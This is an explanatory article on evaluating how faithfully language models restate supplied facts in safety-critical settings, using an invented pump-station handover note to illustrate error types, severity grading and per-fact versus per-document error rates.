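# Measuring How Faithfully Language Models Restate Supplied Facts in Safety-Relevant Tasks

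## What does it mean for a model to restate supplied facts faithfully?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People commonly use language models to put existing facts into words for a person or another program that will act on them. These facts might come from a patient record, a set of sensor readings or another program's output. A *source fact* is a fact in the material the model receives for the task. A *restatement* is text that passes on source facts, such as a summary, note, message or answer. *Faithfulness* is agreement between a restatement and its source.

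Several industrial systems follow this pattern. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) uses conventional statistical detectors to decide whether an odd reading comes from the process itself, a failing instrument or corruption on the data path. A language model then explains the decision to an operator in two or three sentences. When Klymenko instead asked four language models to find the cause from the same evidence, they were right in 47% to 59% of 260 incidents, against 90% for the detectors. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) has a model turn a structured fault record for rotating machinery into a maintenance report in which every number must match the record exactly. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini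 writes explanations for plant operators from entries that list a fault, the equipment concerned and the required action.

People were passing on safety-relevant facts long before models were, and sometimes did it badly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its guidance page *Shift handover*, gives the goal of a handover as "accurate reliable communication of task-relevant information" and expects the incoming shift to cross-check what it receives. At Sellafield in 1983, highly radioactive liquor went into the sea after communication between shifts failed. The official inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster listed failure to pass on information at handover among the disaster's many causes.

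### An invented example: the handover note

At a hypothetical pump station, a monitoring program passes ten facts to a language model at the end of each shift, and the model writes the handover note. The equipment and all the numbers are also invented.

| Source fact | Value in the program's record |
|---|---|
| Equipment tag | P-204 |
| Discharge pressure | 8.6 |
| Unit | bar |
| Limit | 8.0 |
| Time of reading | 04:10 |
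| Valve state | bypass valve V-31 closed |
| Negated condition | standby pump P-205 **not** ready for use |
| Cause | blocked outlet filter |
| Required action | clean the filter |
| Deadline | 10:00 |

A faithful note might read: "At 04:10 the discharge pressure on P-204 was 8.6 bar, above the 8.0 bar limit, because of a blocked outlet filter. Bypass valve V-31 is closed. Standby pump P-205 is not ready for use. Clean the filter by 10:00." A *claim* is the smallest piece of the note that a reader could check on its own, such as the closed valve or the time.

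If the note omits the word "not", the incoming shift stops P-204 to clean the filter and relies on a standby pump that does not work, so the station stops pumping. This is a *material error*, meaning a misstatement or omission that could change what the reader does. Leaving out the deadline is also a material error, even if every remaining word in the note is correct, but writing "8.60 bar" for "8.6 bar" is not. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, likewise counts an omission as a failure of faithfulness when the task calls for a complete account of the input. Models can make many other errors when restating supplied facts, from swapping units to inventing causes.

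The station's safety assessor is the engineer who must show in writing that the station is safe enough to run. The assessor has written that 99% of handover notes contain no material error, but nobody has measured this.

### How a model can misstate a fact in plain view

When a standard model restates "8.6" from the record in the note, it generates the number anew, because it has no paste operation. The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each next token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, typically many thousands of them. It then outputs one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The "8.6" in the note came out right because the record in the input made those tokens by far the most probable.

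Models get a lot of practice copying text during training. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in a widely used training collection had occurred earlier in the same stretch of text. Many *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier positions to the current one, learn to specialise in copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) traces faithful and hallucinated output to the activity of a small set of these heads. But training does not guarantee that a model will copy correctly. Godey and Artzi showed that standard models fail even a trivial artificial copying task once the vocabulary is large enough, and that adding a component that points directly at a position in the input improved small models.

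Models make the most mistakes when restating numbers. In ordinary prose, grammar and meaning help keep a sentence correct, but a sentence reads just as well with 6.8 bar in it as with 8.6. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eleven open models had to copy lists of 28-digit numbers into program code. They copied the whole list correctly in 909 of 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, but in none of 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. Part of this drop is due to compounding. If a model copies each item correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it copies all *N* correctly with probability *q^N*, so 99.9% accuracy per item gives a perfect list of 100 about 90% of the time and a perfect list of 500 about 61% of the time. The measured drop was steeper than that. The model keeps no counter of which items it has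 already written, so it loses its place in a long list, and a limit on output length may have cut some runs short.

The experiment shows that a model may not reproduce a fact even when it is in the input. The results don't predict the error rate for a ten-fact note, because the lists were far longer and stranger than anything in a handover. The models also differed enormously, and gpt-oss-120b copied the 100-number list perfectly every time.

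A model's training can also lead it to misstate supplied facts. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the memorized capital in 30% of cases, and larger models tended to do so more often. The wording of the question had a large effect, and in Qwen3-14B, rewording alone changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. No model has memorized the pressure on an invented pump, but the training data describes many pumps, so a model could plausibly shift an unusual limit or instruction towards the usual one.

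*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens inside Llama-2-7B, by now an old and small model, when it contradicts a correct document in its input. The copying heads usually attended to the right passage, but the information they picked up tended to get lost during generation. At the same time, later layers, which hold much of the model's stored knowledge, tended to add too much of that knowledge to the calculation. Disturbing these components harmed predictions more than disturbing others did, which suggests that they help cause the contradictions and are not just correlated with them.

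### Agreement with the source and truth about the world

*Hallucination* here means content in a restatement that the source contradicts or does not support. Many people use the word for any false statement by a model. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the meaning changed. Researchers in machine translation used the word for output detached from the source text, researchers in summarization used it for unsupported content even when the content was true, and later authors extended it to anything fluent and wrong. The source-based and general senses can conflict. As Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *FaithBench*, if a passage claims that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination in the source-based sense even though it is true.

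Suppose the pressure gauge at the pump station reads high, and the real pressure at 04:10 was 7.1 bar. Four statements in the note could then fall out like this:

| | True of the station | False of the station |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the record** | "V-31 is closed." | "The pressure was 8.6 bar." The model has copied a wrong reading faithfully. |
| **Contradicts the record, or has no support in it** | "The filter was last cleaned in March." It was, but the record contains nothing about it. | "P-205 is ready for use." |

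In the top right cell, the note counts as correct even though it repeats the gauge's wrong reading of 8.6 bar. A reader who acts on that figure comes to the same harm as if the model had introduced the error. One reason to count the note as correct is that the assessor already has a failure rate for the gauge, so counting the fault against the model too would count it twice. Klymenko's experiment gives a better reason. In 26 of the 260 incidents, the detectors had reached the wrong decision, and every explanation that the system accepted restated that decision as given. When the four models were asked to find the cause themselves in those 26 cases, three were right once each. The fourth was right nine times, but it also disagreed with the detectors in 89 of the 234 cases where they had been correct, so letting it overrule them would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

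The same behaviour can therefore be a success in one test and a failure in another. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that nine standard attention-based models repeated a false fact planted in a 31-line passage 91.1% of the time on average. That rate is alarming in a system meant to resist misinformation, but it is roughly what the designer wants in one that writes handover notes. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating hallucination has to state what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For the handover note, the program's record takes precedence.

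The bottom left cell is more debatable. Bao and colleagues label some hallucinations "benign" because common knowledge supports them and a reader would accept or even welcome them. In a handover note, adding the date of the last cleaning may well be harmless, and then it is not a material error. It is still a hallucination, because the incoming shift cannot tell an addition that happens to be correct from one that is made up.

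### The other "faithfulness"

Researchers also use *faithful* in a different sense. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions given to twelve open-weight models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

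*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) separates *process faithfulness*, which Young measured, from *context faithfulness*, meaning support in the supplied text. A reasoning step can have either without the other. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the steps before it were sound. In the paper's hand-checked test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one step unfaithful to the context still ended in the correct answer. The incoming shift at the pump station reads only the note, so a percentage from the process-faithfulness literature cannot replace the assessor's 99%.

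### Why the assessor needs the figure, and what it leaves open

The note is one link in a chain that runs from the gauge through the program and the model to the person who cleans the filter. Engineers assess such chains by giving each link a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when called on once, and then calculating how reliable the whole chain is. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sets out such a method for systems built from several language models. The method needs test results for each model, a record or estimate of how people use the system, and the logic that combines the parts. The calculation is incomplete without a failure probability for the model.

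The assumed 99% implies a failure probability of 0.01 per note. At three shifts a day, the station produces 1,095 notes a year, so about 11 would contain a material error. At 99.9%, about one would, and at 95%, about 55. The number of errors the incoming shift's cross-check has to catch depends almost entirely on which of these rates is right.

The pass rate on automatic checks can be mistaken for a measure of faithfulness. Klymenko's system checked every explanation against six mechanical rules, one of which required each number in the text to occur in the supplied facts, and 1,296 of 1,300 explanations (99.7%) passed. Klymenko then read 50 that had passed and judged 46 (92%) faithful. The rules could not detect a supplied number used in the wrong role. For example, two explanations said a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, when 40 seconds was the delay between the first alarm and the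 decision. The 92% is also uncertain, because it comes from a small sample and a single reader, who had built the system. Some of the four failures might not have changed what an operator did.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a benchmark score does not by itself establish how reliable a model will be in use, and goes through what an assessor has to settle first. Applied to the handover note, it comes to a string of practical questions:

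- Which errors count as material, and does the 99% refer to whole notes or to single facts?
- Who or what decides that a note is wrong, and how often is that *scorer* itself mistaken?
- What mix of quiet nights and multiple alarms does the station really see? This mix is its *operational profile*, and it can move the result a long way. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another.
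- Are the test notes independent of each other, or do a hundred of them describe the same blocked filter?
- How much confidence does the number of tests justify?
- Which changes to the model, its instructions or its settings would make the result out of date?

The 99% target also needs a justification. Zhao argues that a component's target has to follow from what the whole system requires, allowing for safeguards such as the cross-check. A round number chosen because it sounds high does not meet that test. A usable version of the assessor's sentence, modelled on Zhao's example of a customer-support service, would be "For notes written at this station, over a normal year's mix of shifts, with this version of the model and these instructions, the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a material error is below 1%."

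## In what ways can a supplied fact be restated wrongly?

An assessor counting errors in handover notes looks for three kinds. A note can contradict the record ("P-205 is ready for use"), add something the record does not support ("the night shift has ordered a new filter"), or leave out something the incoming shift needed, such as the 10:00 deadline. Contradictions and unsupported additions are both hallucinations, but an *omission* is not, because it adds nothing wrong to the note.

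A scorer finds hallucinations by checking each claim in the note against the record. To find omissions, the scorer checks whether facts in the record appear in the note, and someone must have decided beforehand which facts the note had to include. This choice is easy at the pump station, where the incoming shift needs all ten facts, but much harder for a summary of a long patient record, which should leave most of the record out. For hospital discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts a missing item as an omission only if it is clinically important and safe care depends on it.

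Some errors fit more than one type. A model that drops "not" from "P-205 is not ready for use" omits a word, but the incoming shift reads a false statement about the pump. It makes more sense to call this a contradiction, and in general to classify an error by what the reader would come to believe.

### Which part of the fact went wrong

It helps to log which part of the fact the model got wrong, because an engineer can't tell what to fix from knowing only that a note contradicts the record. The example of a dropped condition in the last row assumes that the required action in the record was instead "clean the filter after isolating P-204".

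| What went wrong | In the record | In a faulty note |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8.6 | "6.8 bar" |
| Unit | bar | "8.6 psi" |
| Entity | reading from P-204 | "The discharge pressure on P-205 was 8.6 bar" |
| Negation | P-205 not ready for use | "P-205 is ready for use" |
| Time | reading at 04:10, deadline 10:00 | "Clean the filter by 04:10" |
| Cause | blocked outlet filter | "because bypass valve V-31 is closed" |
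| Certainty | cause given outright | "possibly because of a blocked outlet filter" |
| Attribution | reading logged by the monitoring program | "The night operator measured 8.6 bar" |
| Dropped condition | clean the filter after isolating P-204 | "Clean the filter" |

In the time and cause rows, every detail in the faulty note appears in the record, but in a different role. Klymenko's mechanical rules missed the same kind of error when an explanation reused a 40-second delay as how long a value had been stuck.

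A restatement can make a fact sound more or less certain than the source did. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) lists overstatement and understatement as separate errors. At the pump station, overstatement seems worse. If the program had recorded a blocked filter as the *suspected* cause and the note gave it as the cause, the incoming shift would have little reason to look for another. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs a judge model, a language model that scores other models' output, to give a clinical summary full marks for accuracy only if "hedged findings stay hedged".

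Attribution errors change or drop the source of a fact. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a patient's record included the words "He states that he is asymptomatic" but also showed low blood sugar with symptoms. The restatement dropped "He states" and called the patient asymptomatic. Attribution was one of five main categories of error in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*. In the handover note, "the night operator measured 8.6 bar" suggests that a person has confirmed the reading, so the incoming shift might not check it.

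The dropped condition is hard to classify. "Clean the filter" doesn't contradict the record, but somebody who follows it may open a filter housing under pressure. Aali and colleagues would classify this as an omission, because it leaves out context that the reader needs to interpret a claim. That seems right, as long as the scorer also notes that the missing item was a condition.

### Intrinsic, extrinsic and the FRANK types

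Much of the literature uses a different pair of terms for hallucinations, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four by models and one by the BBC's journalists. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it brought in material from outside. One model called Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London, the "former London mayor", which is intrinsic. Another gave his rival Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is extrinsic because that name appears nowhere in the article.

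Between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination, and most of these hallucinations were extrinsic. Hallucinations also appeared in 77% of the sentences that journalists had written to introduce the articles. These introductions often included facts that the rest of the article did not repeat.

The terms are still in use, but their meaning has shifted slightly. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the supplied text and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from that text. This definition usually gives the same result as the 2020 one, but they differ on a sentence such as "V-31 has been closed since 04:10", which combines the valve state with the time of the pressure reading. By the 2020 definition the sentence is intrinsic, because it is built from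 material in the record. By the 2026 definition it is extrinsic, because the record gives no time for the valve and so does not conflict with the sentence. The words "contradiction" and "addition" avoid this problem.

Finer types came a year after the original split. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, objected that a bare verdict of "factual" or "not factual" gives developers little to act on. Their FRANK test set sorts errors into seven types, which they illustrate with a short text about the US drug regulator's approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019:

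- **Relation:** the regulator "rejected" the vaccine.
- **Entity:** it approved a COVID-19 vaccine.
- **Circumstance:** it approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014.
- **Coreference:** a word such as "they" points to the wrong people or to nobody.
- **Discourse link:** the steps in making the vaccine come in the wrong order.
- **Out of article:** the summary mentions trials in China that the text does not.
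- **Grammar:** the sentence is too garbled to mean anything.

In FRANK, three annotators checked each of 2,250 summaries sentence by sentence. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When all three had rejected a sentence, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39. People evidently detect errors more reliably than they classify them. The assessor should therefore calculate the error rate from the factual-or-not verdicts and use the error types to find out what needs fixing. None of FRANK's seven error types covers omissions, since each describes something that is in the summary.

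### RAGTruth

Pagnoni and colleagues worked with summaries of news. The test set *RAGTruth*, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), covers a wider range of restatement, including one task that resembles the handover note. Its name comes from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program fetches relevant documents and puts them into the model's input. There are three tasks:

- 989 everyday questions, each with three passages from which to answer
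- 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses, each with a structured record of facts such as parking and Wi-Fi, plus up to three customer reviews, from which to write an overview
- 943 news articles to summarise

Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, each wrote one response to every item, for a total of 17,790. Annotators marked the exact words, or *span*, of each hallucination. Two people annotated every response independently, and a third reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans. The final dataset has 14,289 spans, which appear in 43.1% of the responses.

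Each unfaithful span is either a *conflict*, which disagrees with the source, or *baseless* content, which the source doesn't support. Both can be evident or subtle, making four types.

| Type | Example in RAGTruth | Equivalent in a handover note |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The record gives reservations as "false"; the overview says the restaurant takes them. | "8.6 psi" |
| Subtle conflict | A law on "disparaging" trademarks becomes a law on "disqualified" ones. | "8.6 bar, close to the 8.0 bar limit" |
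| Evident baseless content | The record lists takeout; the overview offers takeout and delivery. | "The night shift has ordered a new filter." |
| Subtle baseless content | A recipe's "onions" become "cooked onions". | "V-31 is closed as a precaution." |

Restatements more often added baseless content than contradicted the source. The additions were often related to something in the source, as when a restatement added delivery to a mention of takeout. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* describes a similar case, in which a patient had a laboratory test of iron binding and the restatement included treatment with iron supplements.

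The business overviews are the closest match to the handover note, because the model has to turn named fields into prose. They also had the most hallucinations of the three tasks, in 68.6% of responses, compared with about 30% for the questions and the news. Those figures are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones, but the way the models failed is still instructive. Some fields in the business records were empty, and models often took an empty field to mean "no". Niu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination and gave it its own tag. In GPT-4's overviews the tag covers 209 of 354 marked spans, so counting these cases more than doubled that model's total. At the pump station, an empty alarm field may mean that the alarm sensor is dead, in which case "No alarms overnight" would be a dangerous invention.

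Even careful annotators miss a great deal. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers relabelled 408 RAGTruth samples, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. RAGTruth, like FRANK, also fails to capture omissions. Annotators highlight words in the response, so they cannot mark a missing deadline, and a response with no marks may still lack something essential.

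### Severity

Two errors of the same type can differ in whether they are material. Suppose one note gives the pressure as 8.7 bar and another gives it as 7.6, each with one wrong digit. The incoming shift can still tell from the first note that the pressure is above the limit, and cleans the filter. The second note makes the pressure appear to be within the limit, so the shift may well leave the filter alone, which makes only the second error material.

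The average amount of editing that drafts need doesn't show how serious their errors are. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot study of 356 clinical notes drafted by software that listens to the consultation. The median share of text that needed editing was 9%, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have led to serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

*CuraView* (2026) ranks seven types of error in clinical documents by risk, with direct conflicts with documented facts, such as wrong test results, at the top. That ranking may be a reasonable guide to what to check first, but it can be wrong about individual errors. If a record only describes pump P-205 as not ready, a restatement that adds "The night shift tested P-205 at 03:00 and it ran normally" doesn't conflict with the record, but it could still persuade the incoming shift to rely on the pump.

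Grading each error separately is safer. Aali and colleagues had physicians grade the risk of 840 model-written medical texts on four levels, each tied to an action: no review needed, review optional, review required, or rewrite required. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) instructs a judge model to decide only whether a clinician would come away with a meaningfully different understanding of the patient than the source supports. This is close to asking whether an error is material, although a reader can misunderstand something without acting differently.

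### The tumour-board taxonomy

A molecular tumour board is a panel of specialists that recommends cancer treatment on the basis of a tumour's genetic findings. Its reports, called protocols, are too technical for most patients. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, tested whether models could rewrite them in plain German, and devised an error taxonomy for the purpose. Every error gets three labels:

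| Label | Options |
|---|---|
| Type | *factual*; *omission*; *noise* (unnecessary or misleading content); *language* (grammar or style) |
| Scope | *internal* (concerns the content of the board's protocol); *external* (concerns general medical knowledge) |
| Severity | *minor* (no effect on safety); *major* (the patient may misunderstand, but harm is unlikely); *critical* (risk of harm) |

Under the scheme, a single critical error makes the whole text unacceptable. Seven oncologists applied it to 50 rewritten protocols, with two oncologists rating each protocol. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on whether a paragraph contained any error and 0.94 on whether it contained a critical one. But critical errors were rare, so much of the 0.94 reflects agreement that a paragraph had none.

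The scope label is the unusual part of Pakull and colleagues' scheme. A patient who reads that a tumour has a certain biomarker needs to know what a biomarker is, and the board's protocol does not explain it. They argue that treating every addition as an error would penalise the model for giving explanations that patients need. Their scheme therefore does not count a correct explanation as an error. A wrong explanation is an external factual error, and leaving out an explanation the patient needed is an external omission.

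### Are additions ever acceptable?

This dispute predates the tumour-board study. Maynez and colleagues labelled every addition as a hallucination but considered true additions acceptable if they improve the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that true additions could improve a summary. Chen and colleagues include a "supplementary" label in their test set and count sentences with that label as faithful.

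Yu and colleagues apply a strict rule, treating any claim that the supplied documents don't support as unfaithful, even if it is true. Their example is a customer asking whether a subscription includes priority email support. Such details vary between plans and change over time, so the model's memory of them is unreliable, and an auditor who has only the documents could not check the answer. Niu and colleagues are just as strict, because models often get detailed facts wrong and have outdated knowledge, but they tagged additions that might be true so that others could apply a looser rule.

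The evidence supports the strict view, at least for older models. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations (additions the source does not support) were wrong. In RAGTruth, 13.5% of all marked spans are tagged as possibly true. Current models know more, so more of their additions are presumably true, but it still isn't safe to assume that any given one is.

However, the two camps mostly have different kinds of addition in mind. An explanation of what a biomarker is applies to every patient, so an expert can check it once and approve it for all of them. A statement that this patient has already tried a certain drug, or that this filter was last cleaned in March, concerns a particular case, and the scorer may have no way to check it if it is not in the record. A sensible rule for patient texts would allow general explanations and forbid new facts about the particular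 case. The incoming shift at the pump station already knows what a bypass valve does, so the handover note needs no explanations and the assessor can apply the strict view without ruling out anything useful.

### Similar wording is no protection

Developers often score a restatement by how closely its wording matches a text known to be good. A common measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts share and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the record contains the instruction "Keep V-31 closed while cleaning the filter". Here are two restatements of it:

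| Restatement | Words shared with the original | ROUGE-1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep V-31 open while cleaning the filter" | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | reversed |
| "Do not open V-31 during filter cleaning" | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | preserved |

The restatement that would have the shift open the valve scores twice as high as the correct one.

Pakull and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B with real patient protocols, first without and then with an example written by an expert. With the example, the model's median ROUGE-1 score against the expert's own versions rose from 0.53 to 0.67. BERTScore, which compares the estimated meaning of words and doesn't require exact matches, rose from 0.53 to 0.63. But the number of protocols with at least one critical error also rose, from 5 out of 25 to 10 out of 25. With so few cases, this increase was not statistically significant, but the oncologists' comments suggest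 a cause. In six protocols, the model had copied content from the example into another patient's text. For one patient, it left out the board's recommendation of assessment for a clinical trial and instead recommended olaparib, a drug that appeared in the example but not in the patient's protocol.

Putting a sample note in the instructions for the pump station's model carries the same risk. A pressure or pump number from the sample is not a source fact, even though it is in the model's input.

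### A coding sheet for the handover note

The scorer needs the record, the note and the list of ten required facts, and then works through five steps:

1. Look for each required fact in the note. Mark it as correct, contradicted or missing.
2. Look up each remaining claim in the record. Mark it as an addition if the record neither supports nor contradicts it. An empty field means "unknown", never "no".
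3. Give each error its own row. Enter what went wrong: number, unit, entity, negation, time, cause, certainty, attribution, condition or other.
4. For an addition, note whether it is known to be true and whether it came from a sample in the instructions.
5. Grade the severity on the assumption that the incoming shift believes the note. The shift's cross-check might catch the error, but the assessor accounts for the cross-check separately.

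The grades are:

- **1:** The shift would do the same as with a correct note.
- **2:** The shift would do something different, but without danger to people or to the pumping.
- **3:** Someone could get hurt, or the station could stop pumping.

Grades 2 and 3 are material errors.

Take this faulty note: "At 04:10 the discharge pressure on P-204 was 8.6 psi, above the 8.0 bar limit, because of a blocked outlet filter, last cleaned in March. Bypass valve V-31 is closed. Standby pump P-205 is ready for use. Clean the filter." The completed sheet would look like this:

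| In the note | In the record | Type | What went wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8.6 psi" | 8.6 bar | contradiction | unit | 2: the shift goes to check the gauge before doing anything else |
| "last cleaned in March" | nothing | addition (true, not from a sample) | other | 1: the filter needs cleaning either way |
| "P-205 is ready for use" | P-205 not ready for use | contradiction | negation | 3: the shift stops P-204 and has no working pump |
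| no deadline | 10:00 | omission | time | 2: the shift may leave the filter until the afternoon |

The grade for omitting the deadline is debatable. If P-204 cannot safely run above its limit until the afternoon, the grade should be 3. Before scoring starts, someone who knows the pump has to determine whether it can.

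## Should the rate be counted per fact, per sentence or per document?

Suppose a scorer checks 100 handover notes from the pump station. Every record contains the ten required facts, and every note has four sentences. Ninety notes are perfect. Of the other ten, five leave out the deadline, three give a wrong pressure, and two add a date for the last filter cleaning that the record doesn't contain. The error rate for this batch ranges from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the unit.

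| Unit | Errors | Out of | Error rate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 wrong pressures, 2 additions | 997 claims in the notes | 0.5% | How often is a statement in the note wrong or unsupported? |
| Source fact | 3 wrong pressures, 5 omissions | 1,000 required facts | 0.8% | How often does a required fact fail to reach the shift correctly? |
| Sentence | 5 sentences with a wrong pressure or an addition | 400 sentences | 1.25% | How much of the text needs correcting? |
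| Document | 10 notes with any error | 100 notes | 10% | How often does the shift get a note with something wrong in it? |

The notes contain 997 claims and not 1,000 because five deadlines are missing and two dates are extra.

The assessor needs the rate per document, because the incoming shift acts on the whole note and each model call produces one note. The rate per fact is more useful to whoever improves the model's instructions. The rate per sentence is easy to collect but hard to interpret, since the note's first sentence contains six facts and its second contains one.

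Published results show gaps just as wide between per-claim and per-response rates. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 systems, each a model combined with the software that runs it, on 230 financial questions. It counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing the system had looked up supported it and outside evidence refuted it. Depending on the system, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim. Two systems had the same per-response rate, 41.7%, although one hallucinated 0.62% of its claims and the other 2.38%. The first wrote about 127 claims per response and the second about 39.

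### From facts to documents

If each fact has a probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, then the share of documents with all *n* facts correct is *(1 − p)^n*. This is the same compounding that makes long lists hard to copy. For the station's 1,095 notes a year it gives:

| Facts restated correctly | Clean ten-fact notes | Faulty ten-fact notes a year | Clean thirty-fact notes |
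|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 11 | 97.0% |
| 99.5% | 95.1% | 54 | 86.0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 105 | 74.0% |

An assessor who mistook a measured rate of 99% per fact for a rate per note would expect 11 faulty notes a year but get about 105. The formula also leaves out additions because they are not source facts, so they need a separate count.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares the formula with observed results. The models judged medical trials for bias rather than restating facts, but each assessment had to satisfy ten logical rules, so the same arithmetic applies. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 98.88% of the rules. The formula predicts that 89.35% of its assessments would satisfy all ten, and 88.99% did. For the weaker Qwen3 32B, the formula predicts 11.90%, and the observed rate was 8.80%.

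The real share of clean notes can be lower than the formula predicts when some facts are harder than others. If each note has ten facts, a model that always leaves out the deadline and makes no other mistake gets 90% of the facts right. The formula predicts that 35% of its notes will be clean, but none are, because every note is missing the deadline.

Clustering has the opposite effect, because the same number of errors affects fewer notes. On a night with several alarms, a model that confuses P-204 with P-205 may get four facts wrong in one note, while the notes from quiet nights are perfect. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found this pattern in systems that look up legal texts and answer questions about them. One system built on GPT-5 answered 149 questions about the EU's data protection law and made 51 hallucinated claims, which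 appeared in 30 of the answers (20.1%). If the 51 had been spread at random, they would have affected about 43 answers. Some of the clustering arises because the answers varied a lot in length, and a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. The faulty responses averaged 1.5 hallucinations for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini.

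The assessor can put bounds on the share of faulty documents without knowing how strongly errors cluster. At 99.9% accuracy per fact, a year's 10,950 facts include about 11 errors, which must fall in at least two notes and at most 11. In general, if each document has *n* facts and a share *p* of all facts are wrong or missing, the share of documents with an error lies between *p* and *n × p*, however the errors cluster. When errors are rare, the independence formula gives almost the same answer as the upper bound, so it can greatly overestimate the number of faulty notes if errors cluster but can hardly underestimate it. Clustering is a bigger problem in testing, where a thousand facts from a hundred notes can carry much less information than a thousand independent facts.

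Extending the formula to longer notes is riskier, because *p* may rise with length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers three possible reasons: early errors lead to later ones, the model has more text to keep track of, and the model runs out of facts it is sure of. The last concerns recall from training, but the first two could also affect a thirty-fact note.

### The strict rule and the average

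Counting per document requires a rule for combining the verdicts on individual claims or sentences into one. Under the strict rule, a single unsupported claim makes the whole document unfaithful. The alternative is to average the verdicts. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, which scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under averaging. Most test sets for summaries assume the strict rule, but people asked for one verdict on a whole summary tend to judge more as if they were averaging.

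A handover note with nine correct facts and one error, listing pump P-205 as ready for use when it isn't, scores 0.9 if the score is averaged over facts. The shift still ends up without a working pump, so the assessor should use the strict rule, which fails a note for any error. The average is better for tracking improvement because it rises when errors drop from three per note to one, while the note fails under the strict rule in both cases.

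Another practical advantage of the strict rule is that it depends much less on how the scorer divides the text. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, had models describe neighbourhoods from a supplied set of figures. His conventions count three claims in "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", because a figure and the interpretation drawn from it count separately. Items in a list also count separately, but a description of a mix of things counts as one claim. Other equally reasonable conventions would give different rates. A wrong unit in the handover note makes 25% of the claims wrong if the scorer treats each sentence as one claim, and 10% if the scorer splits the note into ten facts, but the note fails the strict rule either way.

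### Claims made and facts required

*Precision* is the share of the restatement's claims that the source supports. *Completeness* is the share of required facts that the restatement gives correctly. In the batch of 100 notes, precision is 992 out of 997 and completeness is 992 out of 1,000. But a note that says only "Bypass valve V-31 is closed" has a precision of 100% and a completeness of 10%, and it passes the strict rule if the scorer checks only the claims made. A handover note should therefore count as correct only if every claim is supported and every required fact is included.

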